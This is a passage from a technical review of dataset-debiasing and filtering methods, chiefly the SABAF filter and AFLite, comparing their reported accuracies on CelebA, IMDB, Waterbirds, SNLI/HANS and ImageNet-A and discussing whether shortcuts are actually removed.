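The extra data does not have to be balanced. Li and colleagues did not correct the extra FFHQ faces for any link between hair and sex. On Colored MNIST, they strengthened the link between colour and digit in the extra images, and the filter still beat ordinary training as long as that link was moderately weaker than perfect. They list the filter's sensitivity to this link as a limitation.

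### CelebA with no blond men

For the extreme case, Li and colleagues trained hair-colour classifiers on the 89,754 biased photographs. They tested the classifiers on the unbiased set of 720 images and separately on the 360 bias-conflicting images within it, and averaged the results over five runs.

They compared the filter with six target-specific methods that change how the classifier trains but not the images. *Learning Not to Learn* trains a second network to predict sex from the features, and trains the feature extractor to make that prediction fail. *EnD* (2021) pushes apart the features of people of the same sex. CSAD, from *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021), learns one set of features for the target label and another for the shortcut, and reduces the information the two sets share. Domain-independent training uses shared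 features but a separate classifier for each sex. The other two are Learning from Failure and a contrastive method called BCL.

| Method | Unbiased test set | Bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Ordinary training | 66.11% | 33.89% |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 64.81% | 29.72% |
| Domain-independent training | 66.83% | 33.94% |
| Learning from Failure | 64.43% | 30.45% |
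| *EnD* | 66.53% | 31.34% |
| CSAD | 63.24% | 29.13% |
| BCL | 65.30% | 33.44% |
| SABAF filter | 66.31% | 32.22% |
| SABAF filter with FFHQ | 71.53% | 47.17% |
| SABAF filter with generated faces | 71.37% | 48.06% |

A classifier that used only sex would score 50% on the unbiased set and zero on the bias-conflicting images. The ordinarily trained classifier scored 33.89% on the bias-conflicting images, so it evidently learned something about hair. No method, including the filter, did appreciably better without extra face images.

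With extra faces, the filter gained about five points on the unbiased set and about 15 on the bias-conflicting images. Its best accuracy on the bias-conflicting images, 48.06%, is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Half of the unbiased set is bias-aligned, so the table implies that accuracy on that half is about 98% for ordinary training and 95% to 96% for the filter with extra faces. The classifier still relies heavily on signs of sex, since its accuracy differs by nearly 50 points between the two halves.

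Labels for sex contributed less to this gain than one might expect. The self-supervised method of Li and colleagues, which needs no such labels, scored 70.19% and 44.23% with generated faces. Without those faces, it did worse than ordinary training. Group DRO scored 63.82% and 34.23%. Two of its four groups were empty, so it had no bias-conflicting images to give more weight.

The pattern was starker on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income and the shortcut is sex. Ordinary training scored 50.59% on the unbiased set and 1.19% on the bias-conflicting records, almost exactly what predicting from sex alone would give. The filter did no better by itself, but reached 74.93% and 57.63% with extra records. These records were unusually helpful because they came from a version of the training set already balanced by income and sex, with the income labels then hidden from the filter.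 Someone without income labels could not have balanced the data this way.

### The original CelebA training set

With all 162,770 photographs, the filter raised accuracy from 75.92% to 89.81% on the unbiased set and from 52.52% to 85.29% on the bias-conflicting images. The table also gives the average over the 23 tasks that share one filter, such as detecting smiles, bangs or a double chin.

| Method | Hair, unbiased | Hair, bias-conflicting | 23 tasks, unbiased | 23 tasks, bias-conflicting |
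|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.92% | 52.52% | 78.08% | 71.85% |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 83.78% | 80.54% | 78.43% | 75.03% |
| Domain-independent training | 89.75% | 86.38% | 80.83% | 76.45% |
| Learning from Failure | 84.24% | 81.24% | 79.31% | 75.82% |
| *EnD* | 91.21% | 87.45% | 81.14% | 77.03% |
| CSAD | 89.36% | 87.53% | 80.45% | 76.20% |
| BCL | 91.27% | 87.61% | 81.02% | 77.81% |
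| SABAF filter | 89.81% | 85.29% | 81.62% | 78.76% |
| SABAF filter with FFHQ | 90.86% | 88.06% | 82.62% | 79.78% |
| SABAF filter with generated faces | 90.01% | 88.72% | 83.24% | 80.23% |

For hair colour, the best target-specific methods, *EnD* and BCL, beat the plain filter by about one and a half points on the unbiased set and by more than two on the bias-conflicting images. With extra faces, the filter does slightly better than they do on the bias-conflicting images but not on the unbiased set.

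The plain filter has the best averages over the 23 tasks, but its lead of half a point to a point is smaller than the spread between runs, so the results are best read as a tie. That is still a good result for a method that doesn't use the target labels. Not needing labels is a reason to prefer it for many tasks, but not for a single task whose labels are already available.

The averages cover tasks of very different difficulty. Ordinary training already detects eyeglasses with 99.24% accuracy on the unbiased set, which leaves little room for improvement. Heavy make-up is much harder because the CelebA labels record it for 66% of women and 0.28% of men. For that task, the filter raised accuracy from 62.00% to 76.82% on the unbiased set and from 33.75% to 54.09% on the bias-conflicting images.

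Each part of the filter's training loss contributed to these results. Average accuracy over the 23 tasks fell from 81.62% to 76.91% without the mutual information loss, to 73.54% without the attribute loss, and to 43.83% without the reconstruction loss. All three are below the 78.08% from ordinary training on unfiltered photographs. Raising the weight on the attribute loss from 50 to 60, which removes information about sex more aggressively, lowered accuracy by nearly two points. The weights in the final filter are the ones that did best on the unbiased test set, so the main results may be slightly inflated if Li and colleagues chose the weights from these figures.

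A filter can work on a dataset it was not trained on. A filter trained only on FFHQ and then applied to CelebA averaged 80.01% over the 23 tasks on the unbiased set, two points above ordinary training.

### Between the two extremes

Li and colleagues also built a series of training sets between these extremes by adding back bias-conflicting photographs in steps. They define a method's breaking point as the weakest bias at which it does no better than ordinary training.

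On CelebA, the breaking point was an H(Y|A) of 0.0204 nats for the filter, CSAD, BCL, domain-independent training and Learning from Failure. Judging by the group counts, that is about 280 bias-conflicting photographs among 90,000. The breaking point was 0.0365 for Learning Not to Learn (about 550 photographs) and 0.0642 for EnD (about 1,110). A few hundred counterexamples are therefore enough for most methods to start working. The results cannot rank the first five methods, because 0.0204 was the lowest nonzero value tested. Colored MNIST allowed finer steps, and there the filter withstood a stronger bias than the four other methods tested, with CSAD close behind.

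Li and colleagues summarise accuracy over the whole range of bias strengths by the area under each curve. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives an average accuracy on the unbiased set of about 70% for ordinary training, 79% for BCL, 83% for the filter and 87% for the filter with FFHQ. These averages are the best evidence for the plain filter on hair colour. They suggest that it has an advantage at intermediate strengths of bias, since it has none at either end.

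Methods that add generated images had the same trouble with the extreme set. The best of four, GAN-Debiasing, scored 66.83% on the unbiased set, within noise of the score from ordinary training. Another, BiaSwap, transfers the shortcut's appearance from bias-conflicting images to other images, but the extreme set has no bias-conflicting images. When trained on the original set, BiaSwap scored 88.83% on the unbiased images and 85.45% on the bias-conflicting ones, almost the same as the filter. For heavy make-up, it scored slightly higher than the plain filter. All four methods double the number of training images for the classifier, while the filter leaves it unchanged.

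### Giving the rivals the extra faces

The comparison in the extreme case favours the filter, because it received extra photographs and the other methods did not. Li and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary hair-colour classifier, used it to label the FFHQ faces, and gave every method the labelled faces together with the biased photographs. They did this twice, first with a classifier trained on the biased photographs and then with one trained on the original CelebA set. Each cell below gives accuracy on the unbiased set, then on the bias-conflicting images.

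| Method | Labeller trained on biased photographs | Labeller trained on original set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.02% / 35.25% | 67.21% / 39.43% |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 67.47% / 40.56% | 72.84% / 44.85% |
| Domain-independent training | 70.61% / 46.89% | 76.82% / 50.13% |
| Learning from Failure | 69.42% / 45.54% | 75.59% / 48.21% |
| *EnD* | 67.65% / 42.85% | 72.92% / 48.52% |
| CSAD | 68.18% / 46.51% | 75.48% / 49.42% |
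| BCL | 70.43% / 46.86% | 77.61% / 50.34% |
| SABAF filter | 72.05% / 48.72% | 78.79% / 52.72% |

The filter still scores highest in both columns, but its lead is much smaller. With FFHQ and no hair labels, it had scored 71.53% and 47.17%. Domain-independent training comes within a percentage point of both figures using labels from a classifier that gets only a third of bias-conflicting images right. Most of the filter's advantage in the extreme case therefore came from having more faces. Its remaining advantage is convenience, since it can use the extra faces without a labelling step for each task.

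The right-hand column describes a less realistic situation. A labeller trained on the original set has already learned from blond men with correct labels, and anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly. (The paper's captions disagree about whether the methods in this column also trained on the original set. Their scores suggest not, since the filter reaches 89.81% when it does.)

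### IMDB: predicting sex when age is the shortcut

On IMDB, sex is the target label and age is the shortcut. Later papers use the two splits from *Learning Not to Learn*. EB1 has 36,004 images of women under 30 and men aged 40 and over, and EB2 has 16,800 images of women aged 40 and over and men under 30. A separate test set of 13,129 images contains both sexes in both age ranges. A classifier is trained on one split, then tested on the other split and the test set.

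Li and colleagues report these results. BlindEye, from *Turning a Blind Eye*, trains features from which an age classifier can only give equal probabilities for every age class. BackMI, from *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020), uses a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the features and age, and minimises it.

| Method | Train EB1, test EB2 | Train EB1, test set | Train EB2, test EB1 | Train EB2, test set |
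|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% | 84.4% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| BlindEye | 63.7% | 85.6% | 57.3% | 69.9% |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 68.0% | 86.7% | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| BackMI | 69.1% | 87.6% | 65.1% | 76.2% |
| *EnD* | 65.5% | 87.2% | 69.4% | 78.2% |
| CSAD | 70.4% | 87.0% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| SABAF filter | 73.1% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| SABAF filter with generated faces | 75.7% | 88.3% | 70.3% | 79.2% |

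The filter with generated faces ranks first in every column. Without those faces, the filter clearly leads only when trained on EB1 and tested on EB2. The second column is the least informative because its test set shares EB1's bias toward young women and older men, so a classifier that relies on age does well on it.

The first column has a different problem, which is that EB2 contains 15,056 men and only 1,744 women. A classifier that called everybody a man would score 89.6%, well above every method in the table. Accuracy on EB2 is mostly accuracy on young men, and a method could improve it by answering "man" more often. Separate accuracies for men and women would show whether that happened.

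The scores for ordinary training, BlindEye and *Learning Not to Learn* match those in the 2018 paper after rounding, so Li and colleagues probably copied at least these three rows instead of running the methods again. If so, some of the filter's lead over these methods could come from differences in how the classifiers were trained.

Age labels determine sex in both EB1 and EB2, so H(Y|A) is zero, as in the extreme version of CelebA. Yet the plain filter gained 13 points on EB2 without any extra faces. This doesn't violate the bound, which only rules out removing age completely while keeping sex. Partial removal can still improve accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that the largest age groups in both splits are 25–29 and 40–44, and that people in these groups look much alike. Age is therefore a much weaker cue in the photographs than in the labels, so calculating H(Y|A) from the labels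 overstates the problem.

Pretraining may be another reason why an extreme bias is sometimes less damaging than the bound suggests. *Learning Not to Learn* also trained a network on pictures of only bright dogs and dark cats. Accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats was 75.0% with ordinary training and 90.3% with the paper's method. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has dogs and cats of many colours, so it had in effect already seen extra data in which brightness did not determine the animal.

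The gain on faces was smaller, from 59.9% to 68.0%. *Learning Not to Learn* attributes this to age and sex not being fully independent, so removing one damages information about the other. The BackMI paper also suggests that age and sex are harder to separate than colour and shape.

The splits can also be used to test age prediction with sex as the shortcut. *Learning Not to Learn* reports that, after training on EB1, accuracy on EB2 rose from 54.3% with ordinary training to 65.3% with its own method and 66.8% with BlindEye. *EnD* reports a rise from 48.91% to 74.25% when training on EB2 and testing on EB1. Li and colleagues did not and could not use their age filter for this task, because it removes the age information the classifier would need. They would have to train a new filter that removes sex instead.

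### Waterbirds and CivilComments

On these two datasets, Li and colleagues report average and worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.26% | 72.60% | 92.64% | 57.42% |
| Learning from Failure | 91.22% | 78.04% | 92.52% | 58.81% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.34% | 86.72% | 91.14% | 69.36% |
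| Group DRO | 93.50% | 91.40% | 88.91% | 69.94% |
| SABAF filter | 93.37% | 92.06% | 91.26% | 69.51% |
| SABAF filter with extra data | 94.24% | 93.21% | 92.42% | 70.25% |

The plain filter matches group DRO within the spread between runs, although group DRO uses target labels as well as shortcut labels. On CivilComments, the filter also has a higher average.

The rows with extra data are weaker evidence. For Waterbirds, Li and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds onto each kind of background. For CivilComments, they chose comments from every combination of toxicity and demographic group. Both steps require target labels, as balancing the Adult records did, even though the filter never receives them. Only the experiments with extra faces test the method's intended use, where the target labels of the additional data are unknown.

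### Rival results since 2024

All the SABAF scores above come from Li and colleagues themselves. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest to repeating their set-up. It uses test sets of the same design, with 720 and 360 images, and also varies the number of bias-conflicting photographs. In its experiments, accuracy on both sets rises as H(Y|A) rises. This supports the claim that the strength of the bias matters, but the paper does not test the filter.

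Other recent papers report good results on CelebA, but they use different tasks or test images, so their scores can't be compared directly with SABAF's. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) tests blond-hair prediction with training sets in which 1% or 5% of images are bias-conflicting. Its weighting method, which needs no sex labels, scored 86.38% and 87.43% respectively, against 80.58% and 86.35% for ordinary training. Learning from Failure did better than ordinary training at 1%, with 85.54%, but worse at 5%, with 80.22%. A method's rank at one strength of bias is evidently a poor guide to its rank at another. *Debiasify* (2024), whose method also needs no shortcut labels, reports higher scores than group DRO on most of its CelebA tasks, such as 71.14% against 62.89% for detecting necklaces.

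The nearest comparison for the IMDB task uses UTK-Face, another face dataset. *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 61.21% for predicting sex with age as the shortcut, compared with 38.69% for an earlier method. Unlike plain accuracy on EB2, worst-group accuracy would reveal a classifier that labeled nearly everyone a man.

*BiasEdit* tests two shortcuts at once, which the SABAF experiments on faces do not. In its version of CelebA, smiling people tend to be young and female. Ordinary training scored 96.62% on test images with the same bias but 46.90% on the worst group. Learning from Failure raised the worst-group score to only 51.08% and lowered the score on the biased images to 62.15%. A SABAF filter that removes signs of sex would leave signs of age in place.

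The hair-colour task may also have problems that the group counts don't show. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong. *Attention IoU* (2025) measured how closely the parts of a photograph that a classifier uses to predict a hair attribute match those it uses to recognise sex. As the training data became less biased, the match weakened for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair, which suggests a further link between blond hair and sex that the labels do not record. One possible explanation, proposed in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, is that blond hair is easier to see on women with long hair. If so, H(Y|A) misses part of the shortcut, and a training set with equal numbers of blond men and blond women would still contain some of it.

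## Whether models trained on filtered data generalise better

On CelebA and IMDB, researchers knew the shortcut and could choose test images where it failed. AFLite deletes examples without identifying a shortcut, so a fair test needs data unlikely to share the original dataset's shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues used test sets that other researchers had built independently of SNLI and ImageNet. Filtering helped a great deal on HANS, but the other results were much more mixed.

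### HANS

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on three versions of SNLI: all 550,000 examples, the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and a random sample of 182,000. They trained five models on each version with different random seeds, because scores on test sets like HANS vary a lot between otherwise identical runs. No model trained on HANS examples.

Besides the word-overlap shortcut, HANS tests two narrower ones. The subsequence shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The judge near the actor laughed" would imply "The actor laughed". The constituent shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the judge slept, the actor left" would imply "The judge slept". The table gives accuracy on the examples where each shortcut fails, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

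| Training data | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% (2.2) | 28.2% (3.4) | 21.7% (7.1) |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% (14.7) | 19.6% (5.6) | 13.8% (2.9) |
| AFLite's 182,000 | 94.1% (3.5) | 46.3% (6.0) | 38.5% (15.2) |

The filtered set gives the best average in every column, though it is only a third of the data. The subsequence result is the most convincing, since the gain of 18 points over the full data is three times the larger standard deviation. The constituent gain is nearly as big, but the models trained on the filtered set varied so much that some may have done no better than models trained on everything. Even after filtering, the models got most of the subsequence and constituent examples wrong.

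Part of the gain may also come from the filtered models answering "entailment" less often. The correct answer to every example in this table is "not entailment", which in HANS covers both neutral and contradiction, so a model that did this would score higher here. It would score lower on the other half of HANS, where the shortcuts give the right answer, but Le Bras and colleagues report only the half where the shortcuts fail. AFLite left many more neutral pairs than contradictions in SNLI, and if neutral pairs also outnumbered entailments after filtering, the filtered models may have learned to favour "neutral". Accuracy on both halves of HANS would show how much this matters.

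### Diagnostic tests, stress tests and Adversarial NLI

The same models were also evaluated on two broader tests, NLI Diagnostics and the stress tests. NLI Diagnostics is a set of handcrafted examples sorted by the knowledge or reasoning they require. The stress tests check whether a model handles difficult meanings (competence), irrelevant additions (distraction) and typing errors (noise).

| Test | All of SNLI | AFLite's 182,000 |
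|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics: world knowledge | 51.8% | 53.9% |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6% | 69.9% |
| Stress: competence | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Stress: distraction | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Stress: noise | 79.8% | 79.5% |

Five of the seven differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the full-data models. The largest difference is a loss of 2.7 points on questions about who did what to whom, roughly twice the standard deviation. On world knowledge, the model trained on 182,000 randomly chosen examples scored 56.4%, better than either version in the table, so the gain over the full data can't be due to AFLite's choice of examples.

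The contrast with HANS is understandable because the pairs that AFLite removed from SNLI tended to share more words than those it kept, and HANS was designed to test whether models rely on word overlap. Removing one kind of shortcut may not help on a test of something else.

Adversarial NLI is a harder dataset. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses while a model tried to classify them, and were rewarded when it was wrong. The dataset has three rounds, each with its own training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained models on either the full or the filtered SNLI, trained them further on each round's data, and then tested them.

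| First trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 58.5% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| AFLite's 182,000 | 65.1% | 49.1% | 52.8% |

The first-round gain is large, but these are single runs, and the later gains could easily be noise. There is also no random subset for comparison. A model trained on less SNLI may adapt more readily to new data, in which case a random 182,000 examples would have helped too. It is also unclear how far a gain on this dataset would extend to ordinary text. Phang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on adversarially collected data improved accuracy on other adversarial sets but reduced it on out-of-domain ones.

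### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% on it after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the filtered images and 8.5% after training on a random set of the same size. The smaller EfficientNet-B5 scored 16.5%, 7.2% and 5.9% respectively.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the comparison. Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of equal size isolates the effect of choosing examples, and is the right comparison for someone who can train on only part of the data. Someone who can train on everything needs to know whether filtering beats the full dataset, which also depends on how much having less data hurts performance. The next table separates the two effects, in percentage points, wherever there is a random subset to compare with.

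| Test | Cutting the data at random | Choosing with AFLite instead of at random | Net effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | −31.8 | +37.5 | +5.7 |
| HANS, subsequence | −8.6 | +26.7 | +18.1 |
| HANS, constituent | −7.9 | +24.7 | +16.8 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | +4.6 | −2.5 | +2.1 |
| Stress, competence | −9.5 | +10.7 | +1.2 |
| Stress, noise | −1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
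| ImageNet-A, EfficientNet-B5 | −10.6 | +1.3 | −9.3 |
| ImageNet-A, EfficientNet-B7 | −12.1 | +1.9 | −10.2 |

Models trained on data selected by AFLite nearly always generalise better than models trained on a random subset of the same size. On HANS, this gain more than offsets the loss from training on less data, but on ImageNet-A it offsets less than a sixth of that loss.

Le Bras and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. RoBERTa had learned a lot about language before it was trained on SNLI, so it could do without two thirds of the examples. EfficientNet had to learn everything from ImageNet, which also has many more classes. If they are right, filtering should hurt performance less as pretraining increases. But better pretrained models may also depend less on a dataset's shortcuts, so filtering would also help them less.

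### Dataset cartography

Instead of simple classifiers like AFLite's, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the way a large model's prediction for an example changes while the model trains on it. They trained RoBERTa-large on a whole dataset for E passes and recorded p(e), the probability it gave to the correct label after pass e. Each example then gets two scores:

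confidence μ = (1/E) × Σ p(e)

variability σ = √[ (1/E) × Σ (p(e) − μ)² ]

Suppose the probabilities over five passes are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. The confidence is 0.52 and the variability is 0.28, which is high, so the example is "ambiguous". An example that stays near 0.95 is "easy to learn", and one that stays near 0.05 is "hard to learn".

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on a third of WinoGrande, chosen in different ways, and tested them on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. They averaged the results over three runs.

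| Training data | WinoGrande validation set | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

This ranking supports removing easy examples, but the differences are tiny. The challenge has 273 questions, so AFLite beats the full data by about two questions, and the ambiguous third beats it by four or five. The comparison is also not an independent check on AFLite, because Swayamdipta co-wrote the AFLite paper.

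Training on the ambiguous third also worked well on other tasks, though Swayamdipta and colleagues did not include AFLite in those comparisons. On NLI Diagnostics, models trained on the ambiguous third of SNLI scored 63.5%, against 61.8% for the full data. With MultiNLI, the scores were 66.9% and 65.0%. These are the best of three runs, so they overstate how well each method typically performs. For QNLI, accuracy on an adversarial test set rose from 81.7% to 83.9%. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, so this method avoids most of the accuracy loss that discarding data usually causes, but it requires a full training run first.

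Easy examples were necessary, however. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance, although it could learn from random subsets of most of the same sizes. It could also learn from the 17% subset once they replaced a tenth of it with easy examples. A lack of easy examples may explain why RoBERTa learned nothing useful from the 9,248 training questions that AFLite left in WinoGrande.

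They also found that many hard examples are mislabelled. They flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, trained a small classifier to recognise the flipped examples by their low confidence, and applied the same procedure to SNLI, where it flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. AFLite tends to keep such examples, and if it kept all 15,000, they would make up about 8% of the 182,000 it keeps.

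### Later tests on other tasks

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, used AFLite as a baseline on the task of working out the order of events in a text. One shortcut is to assume events happened in the order the text mentions them. Others involve verb tense, grammatical links and which events usually come first. Fang and colleagues tested models on whole datasets and on subsets where these shortcuts point to the wrong answer.

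On TORQUE, a set of questions about news passages, filtering left overall F1 almost unchanged (75.7 before, 75.8 after) and lowered the average on the conflicting subsets from 73.6 to 72.3. On MATRES, which asks for the relation between two events, filtering lowered overall macro-F1 from 44.9 to 43.4 but raised it from 31.8 to 32.7 on the conflicting subsets. Macro-F1 gives each answer category equal weight. But micro-F1, which gives each example equal weight, fell from 58.0 to 55.1 on those subsets.

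This result is disappointing for AFLite, though Fang and colleagues used a reduced version. They took embeddings from RoBERTa-style models without first training them on the task, scored the examples with 20 classifiers, and deleted every example that scored above 0.8 in a single pass. The full procedure might have done better.

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence that the HANS result does not carry over to every task. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits with coloured backgrounds, digits from photographs of house numbers and computer-generated digits. Average accuracy on these sets was 46.0% without filtering and 33.7% with it. Training on random subsets also gave better results than training on filtered subsets of the same size, so the loss did not come only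 from having less data.

A likely reason is that most MNIST digits are predictable because they are clearly written, not because they contain shortcuts. The classifier trained on unfiltered data scored 98.4% on ordinary MNIST digits. Removing the predictable digits leaves unusual ones, which are poor training data for recognising a normal 7 on a house.

Gokhale and colleagues also adapted the filter to question answering. They trained models to find the answer in a passage without seeing the question, then kept the 10% of examples on which these models did worst. Average exact-match accuracy on six other datasets fell from 32.9% to 21.4%. This is weaker evidence against filtering, because they did not compare it with a random 10%, and removing nine tenths of the data would probably lower accuracy however the rest was chosen. Their results for language inference do favour AFLite, but nearly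 all the figures match those of Le Bras and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

Filtering also did little for toxic-language detection, where classifiers tend to treat swear words as proof of toxicity. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that an ordinary RoBERTa classifier wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained profanity. Using AFLite to select a third of the training tweets reduced the correlation between profanity and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.60, while a random third left it at 0.67, but models trained on the filtered data still learned the association. A weaker correlation in the data evidently does not guarantee a less biased model, since the easy-to-learn third, in which the correlation was 0.77, produced a model with fewer false alarms on harmless tweets containing profanity,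 although it was also less accurate on tweets with profanity.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tested a related approach that masks individual words instead of removing whole reviews. They looked for words, such as "sitcom", that strongly influenced a sentiment classifier on film reviews but not on restaurant reviews, and asked people to confirm that these words did not determine the sentiment. Masking them during training on film reviews changed accuracy on kitchen-product reviews from 87.4% to 87.7% and on electronics reviews from 84.3% to 84.1%. Masking shortcut words in kitchen reviews raised accuracy on film reviews from 71.5% to 72.8%. These effects are small, and they are weak evidence of what deleting whole reviews would do.

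### Models with far more pretraining

RoBERTa is a small model by current standards. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, trained larger language models on 10,000 SNLI examples and compared them with older models trained on all 550,000. They tested both groups of models on six harder sets, including the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, and five easier ones. They did not test AFLite, but their results help to show how much a filter could still improve generalisation.

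| Model | SNLI examples for training | SNLI test set | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

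With less than 2% of the training data, GPT-4o-mini beat RoBERTa-large by 17 points on the harder sets, about as much as AFLite gained on its two best HANS categories. The larger models may have seen some of these test sets during pretraining, which would exaggerate their advantage. But training on SNLI lowered accuracy on the harder sets by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini, so the choice of training examples still matters for models with better pretraining.

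Stacey and colleagues then tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by replacing up to 1,500 of the 10,000 examples with harder ones. The best way to choose existing examples was to take those GPT-4o-mini was least certain about. This raised accuracy on the harder sets by 1.5 points, a little over a quarter of the loss, whereas swapping in random examples had no effect. The gain was statistically significant only when they increased the number of runs from five to twenty. Accuracy on the easier sets did not clearly improve.

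Choosing examples that the model got wrong, which is closer to what AFLite does, did not help. When Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 of those examples, they disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 24% for the uncertain examples and 4% for SNLI as a whole. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels, so a filter that keeps whatever a strong model gets wrong risks collecting mislabelled examples.

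Having a language model write complex new examples worked better for Gemini, with a gain of 2.8 points on the harder sets. But neither this nor any of the selection methods brought either model back to the accuracy it had on those sets before training on SNLI.

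## Whether the shortcut is removed or only harder to detect

A model trained on filtered data can improve even if the shortcut is still in the data. Researchers who write that a filter "removes" a shortcut may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| **Unlinked**: the data no longer connect the shortcut with the target label | Train a classifier to predict the target label from the shortcut alone |
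| **Erased**: a fresh classifier can no longer recover the shortcut | Train a new classifier to predict the shortcut from the filtered inputs, or from a model's features |
| **Unused**: the trained model no longer relies on the shortcut | Change the shortcut in an input, leave the rest alone, and compare the model's answers |

Filtering can break the correlation between a feature and a label without removing the feature from the data. Cutting CelebA to 1,387 photographs of each combination of hair colour and sex removes the correlation between the two, but each person's sex is still visible. The SABAF filter instead targets the visible signs of sex. It alters every face but leaves the labels unchanged, so 94% of the blond people in the filtered training set are still women.

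A correlation in the data also doesn't show that a model uses it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports that classifiers learned a shortcut for four of five planted correlations. On ImageNet, Ozbulak (2025) found that how a vision transformer (a type of image network) is trained strongly affects how much it relies on features outside the object. The same photographs can therefore produce models that use a shortcut to different degrees.

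A simple way to test whether a model uses a shortcut is to evaluate it on examples where the shortcut no longer matches the label. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* does this with a language model trained to tell Spanish code from English prose. Given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted them by language. Average accuracy over a large test set is a less reliable check. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a model can have good average accuracy on new kinds of data while a spurious correlation still causes failures on coherent subsets of that data.

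### How clearly filtered faces still show sex

To test whether filtering had erased information about sex from CelebA photographs, Li and colleagues trained a new classifier to recognise sex in the filtered images. It was right 84.74% of the time on an unbiased test set, compared with 98.25% for unfiltered photographs and 50% for guessing. Filtering made mistakes nearly nine times as common, but sex was still recognisable in most faces. This accuracy implies that the filtered images retained at least 0.27 of the 0.69 nats of information needed to identify sex perfectly, and a better classifier might reveal more.

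They repeated the test with different weights on the filter's losses. The last column gives average accuracy on the 23 tasks unrelated to sex.

| Filter | Sex recognised | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.25% | 78.08% |
| Standard weights | 84.74% | 81.62% |
| No mutual information loss | 95.36% | 76.91% |
| No attribute loss | 97.27% | 73.54% |
| Attribute loss raised from 50 to 60 | 83.45% | 79.82% |
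| Reconstruction loss cut from 100 to 50 | 81.48% | 71.43% |
| Reconstruction loss cut to 10 | 76.21% | 60.81% |
| No reconstruction loss | 70.89% | 43.83% |

If either removal loss is dropped, a new classifier recognises sex almost as well as before. Halving the reconstruction weight to erase more makes sex only three points harder to recognise, but lowers accuracy on the other tasks by ten points, to below its level with no filter. Even with no reconstruction loss, sex is still recognisable well above chance, and accuracy on the other tasks falls below the 50% that guessing would give. Lost information alone would not push accuracy below chance, so the damaged images probably also biased the classifiers toward wrong answers.

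On this evidence, the filter makes sex harder to detect but does not erase it. The compression account of Marty and colleagues would explain how the filter can still improve hair classification when so much of the shortcut remains. In that account, blurring the signs of sex makes a rule based on sex more complicated to describe and less accurate, so a network needs fewer examples before it switches to using hair.

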